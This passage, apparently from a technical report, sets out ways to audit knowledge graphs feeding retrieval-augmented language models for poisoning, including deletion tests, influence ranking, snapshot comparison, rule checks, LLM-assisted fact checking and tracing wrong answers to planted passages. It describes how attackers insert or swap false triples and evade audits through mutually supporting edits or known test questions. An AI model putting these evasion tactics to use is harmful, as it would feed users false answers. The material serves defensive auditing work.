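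The same test can expose a false triple. If an attacker has added (DLL Injection, mitigated by, User Training), deleting that triple changes the answers to A and B, so it scores 2, the same as the true mitigation. An auditor who checks both triples will find the false one.

An attacker could hide from this test by adding a second false triple that leads to the same answer. For example, if Process Injection also had a false link to User Training, a system that checks the broader category would keep giving the false answer after the auditor deleted either link, so both links would score zero. The auditor could expose them by deleting them together, along with any other triples that support the same answer. This weakness follows from how the method works, but no published experiment appears to have measured how often it matters.

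Altering a triple can reveal more than deleting it. A language model may have learned in training how to block DLL injection, in which case deleting the triple that links the attack to its mitigation does not change the answer. If the auditor replaces the true mitigation with a false one and the answer changes, the system is relying on that triple.

The number of tests is manageable if the auditor deletes only the triples that the system retrieves. With 1,000 questions and 30 retrieved triples each, testing each triple once takes 30,000 extra runs. The auditor should first ask each question several times with the graph unchanged, because a language model's answers vary between runs and this variation could look like the effect of a deletion.

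### Influence scores for embedding models

Measuring exactly how each triple affects an embedding model's prediction would require retraining the model after every deletion, so auditors need to estimate the effect. Bhardwaj and colleagues used attribution scores to choose triples for deletion. Auditors can use the same scores to rank triples by their influence on a prediction they want to check.

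For DistMult, the simplest score compares the lists of products made by multiplying each triple's h, r and t number by number. The target triple from the earlier example, with h = (1, 2), r = (1, 0.5) and t = (2, 1), gives the list (2, 1). Suppose one training triple has the list (1, 1) and another has (1, −2). To score each one, the auditor multiplies its list by the target's, number by number, and adds the results. The first triple scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the second scores 2 − 2 = 0, so the auditor would check the first and could leave the second until later.

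In the deletion experiments, such rankings worked well on WN18RR, where entities have few facts, but only slightly better than chance on the denser FB15k-237. Influence audits should therefore work best for entities with few facts, which are also the easiest to attack. The ranking covers only triples that share an entity with the prediction, so it would miss an indirect attack through a neighbour's facts.

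### Hubs and bridges first

An operator who has no record of users' questions can start by checking the graph's hubs and bridges. Cluster sampling groups triples by subject, so it does not favour entities that are the object of many triples. Auditors need to select these hubs separately.

UniqueRank, Cai and colleagues' method, could help identify nodes with no substitute. It models a walker moving through the network. The walker follows a link with 85 percent probability, preferring nodes whose attributes differ from those of their neighbours, and otherwise jumps to a node with similar attributes. A second step selects the final set from the highest-scoring nodes. Cai and colleagues did not test UniqueRank on knowledge graphs, so its use in an audit is only a suggestion.

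### Comparing copies of the graph

Comparing the current graph with an earlier copy finds additions, deletions and changes without sampling. The comparison has to cover individual triples and properties, because totals can stay almost the same when the contents change. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the number of links barely changed although most of the original ones were gone. One attack in *Oracle Poisoning* changed the properties of an existing node, so a list of new nodes would not show the change.

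Wu and colleagues recommend tools that compare snapshots of the graph to detect facts that have become outdated or changed in meaning. For example, software could alert curators when two terms that the graph treats as equivalent become less similar. An active graph may change thousands of times a day, mostly for good reasons, so the auditor must still choose which changes to review. Sorting them by how many answers depend on them would put the riskiest first.

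A snapshot is useful only if somebody made it before the attack. If the graph comes from an authoritative source, the operator can instead rebuild it from that source and compare the two versions. For instance, rebuilding a code graph from the source code should reveal all 19 false nodes and the changed properties.

If a language model extracts the graph from documents, the operator should first build it twice from the same text. The differences between the two versions show how much variation to expect without an attack.

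### What rules can check

SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, lets an operator write rules, called shapes, that software applies to the whole graph. A shape can require the object of "mitigated by" to be a mitigation, or require every technique to have at least one mitigation. Wikidata's property constraints serve a similar purpose. Wu and colleagues recommend automatically running both these checks and tests of how well the graph supports tasks such as link prediction, the way software developers test each change to their code.

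The table applies three possible rules to the malware graph, assuming that it classes User Training as a mitigation.

| Rule | True mitigation deleted | User Training added | User Training replaces the true mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object of "mitigated by" must be a mitigation | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Every technique must have at least one mitigation | Found | Missed | Missed |
| No technique may have more than one mitigation | Missed | Found | Missed |

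None of the rules detects the replacement, because the false value has the right type and the number of links stays the same. The second rule would also flag Process Injection and Rootkit, which had no mitigation in this graph before the attack. The third would reject true facts, since one technique can have several mitigations.

A type check can miss many false facts. FactBench, one of the data sets in Marchesin and Silvello's 2025 study, contains 2,800 facts, about 46 percent of them false. The false facts are true ones changed in ways that keep the entity types valid, so all of them, roughly 1,300, would pass a type check.

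### Automatic detection and fact checking

Some methods look for facts that do not fit the rest of the graph. Ojha and Talukdar's *KGEval* (2016) uses links between facts to extend a small number of human judgements to unchecked facts. Marchesin and Silvello rejected this method because one wrong inference can lead to others and because it does not scale to large graphs.

An embedding model can also flag triples to which it gives low scores. The defence that Xi and colleagues tested against ROAR did this, and it removed many true facts along with the false ones. The scores are also less reliable when the suspect triple is in the training data, because the model has learned to fit it. A better test would divide the graph into ten parts, train on nine and score the tenth, then repeat until every triple has a score from a model that never trained on it. This would still miss groups of false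 triples that support one another.

A language model can check facts against its own knowledge or against documents. Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello (2026) concluded in *LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* that language models are still too unreliable to estimate a graph's accuracy directly. They used the models' verdicts only to sort facts into groups of similar reliability, and people then checked a sample from these groups. Poor verdicts reduce the work saved, but their errors do not carry over into the estimate. On real graphs, this method cut costs by 11 to 54 percent. The language models had to judge only 0.25 percent of the facts, because a smaller model learned to sort the rest.

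Error rates depend heavily on the task. In He's thesis, a language model judged whether answers agreed with the relevant building regulation, and it disagreed with a strict scoring rule on 8 of 58 answers (14 percent, Wilson interval 7 to 25 percent). The provision to compare with each answer was already identified, so this result is weak evidence of how accurately a model can check a graph without a reliable source.

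Even a much better checker would raise too many false alarms on a whole graph. If it caught 90 percent of false nodes and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of true ones, it would flag about 17 of the 19 false nodes in the 42-million-node graph, along with 420,000 true ones. On a list of 500 triples that a sensitivity audit had picked out, it would raise about five false alarms.

### From a wrong answer to its source

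When a user reports a wrong answer, the operator can work backwards. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, designed a system called RAGForensics for this purpose. It needs the question and the wrong answer, but no access to the internal workings of the retriever or the language model:

1. The system retrieves the passages most relevant to the question, for example five.
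2. A language model judges whether each passage led to the wrong answer, without relying on its own knowledge of the subject.
3. The system removes the passages it blames and retrieves five again.
4. It stops when it has judged all the retrieved passages harmless.

Suppose an attacker has added five false passages and four of them are in the first five results. After the system removes those four, the second search returns the one harmless passage and four new ones, including the last false passage. The system removes that one too, and the third search returns only harmless passages. The system has examined ten passages instead of the whole collection, which may contain millions.

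Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three data sets. They report that it identified the poisoned passages accurately and withstood two attacks designed to evade it. The system can also distinguish poisoning from the language model's own mistakes.

If somebody reports a correct answer as wrong, a procedure that looks for the passages behind that answer could wrongly flag true passages. An attacker could try to exploit this to remove genuine documents. The sensible precaution is to have a person review each passage before deleting it.

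Tracing a wrong answer to its source is also harder in a graph extracted from text if the entity descriptions don't record their sources, as in He's tests. The operator may then have to remove a suspect document, rebuild the graph and ask the question again. If the attacker deleted a fact, there is no false text to find, and the operator can identify what is missing only from an earlier copy or the original source.

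### A workable sequence

The sequence below is a proposal that combines these methods. No published study appears to have tested it as a whole. The times for human checking assume 70 seconds per fact.

| Step | Edits it finds | Edits it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the graph with its source or a trusted copy | Additions, deletions and changed properties | False facts already in the source or copy | Little computing, but people must review the differences |
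| 2. Apply rules to every change | Wrong types and missing required links | False values of the right type | Writing and updating the rules |
| 3. Ask test questions with known answers | Any edit that changes those answers | Edits that affect only other questions | Writing the questions, then at least one run for each |
| 4. Delete and alter retrieved triples, then rank them | None directly, but it shows which triples to check | Deleted facts, and false facts that back one another up | About 30 deletion runs per question, plus the alterations |
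| 5. Have people check the top 500 triples against an independent source | Plausible false values on the list | Edits outside the list | About 10 hours |
| 6. Have people check 139 random triples | Widespread errors | Almost all small targeted edits | About 2.7 hours |
| 7. Trace reported wrong answers | False text behind those answers | Deletions, and false answers that nobody reports | A few rounds of model calls per report, plus human review |

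An operator can automate the first three steps and run them after every update. Steps 4 and 5 take more effort, so they make more sense on a regular schedule, such as once a quarter, or when step 1 turns up something suspicious. The random sample is still worth doing because no other step measures the overall error rate.

The answers to the test questions in step 3 must come from outside the graph. The thesis ties each question to the provision of the building regulations that settles it, so an auditor can check a changed answer against the original text. An attacker who learns the questions can choose edits that don't change those answers, so the operator should keep some questions private and replace a few for each audit.
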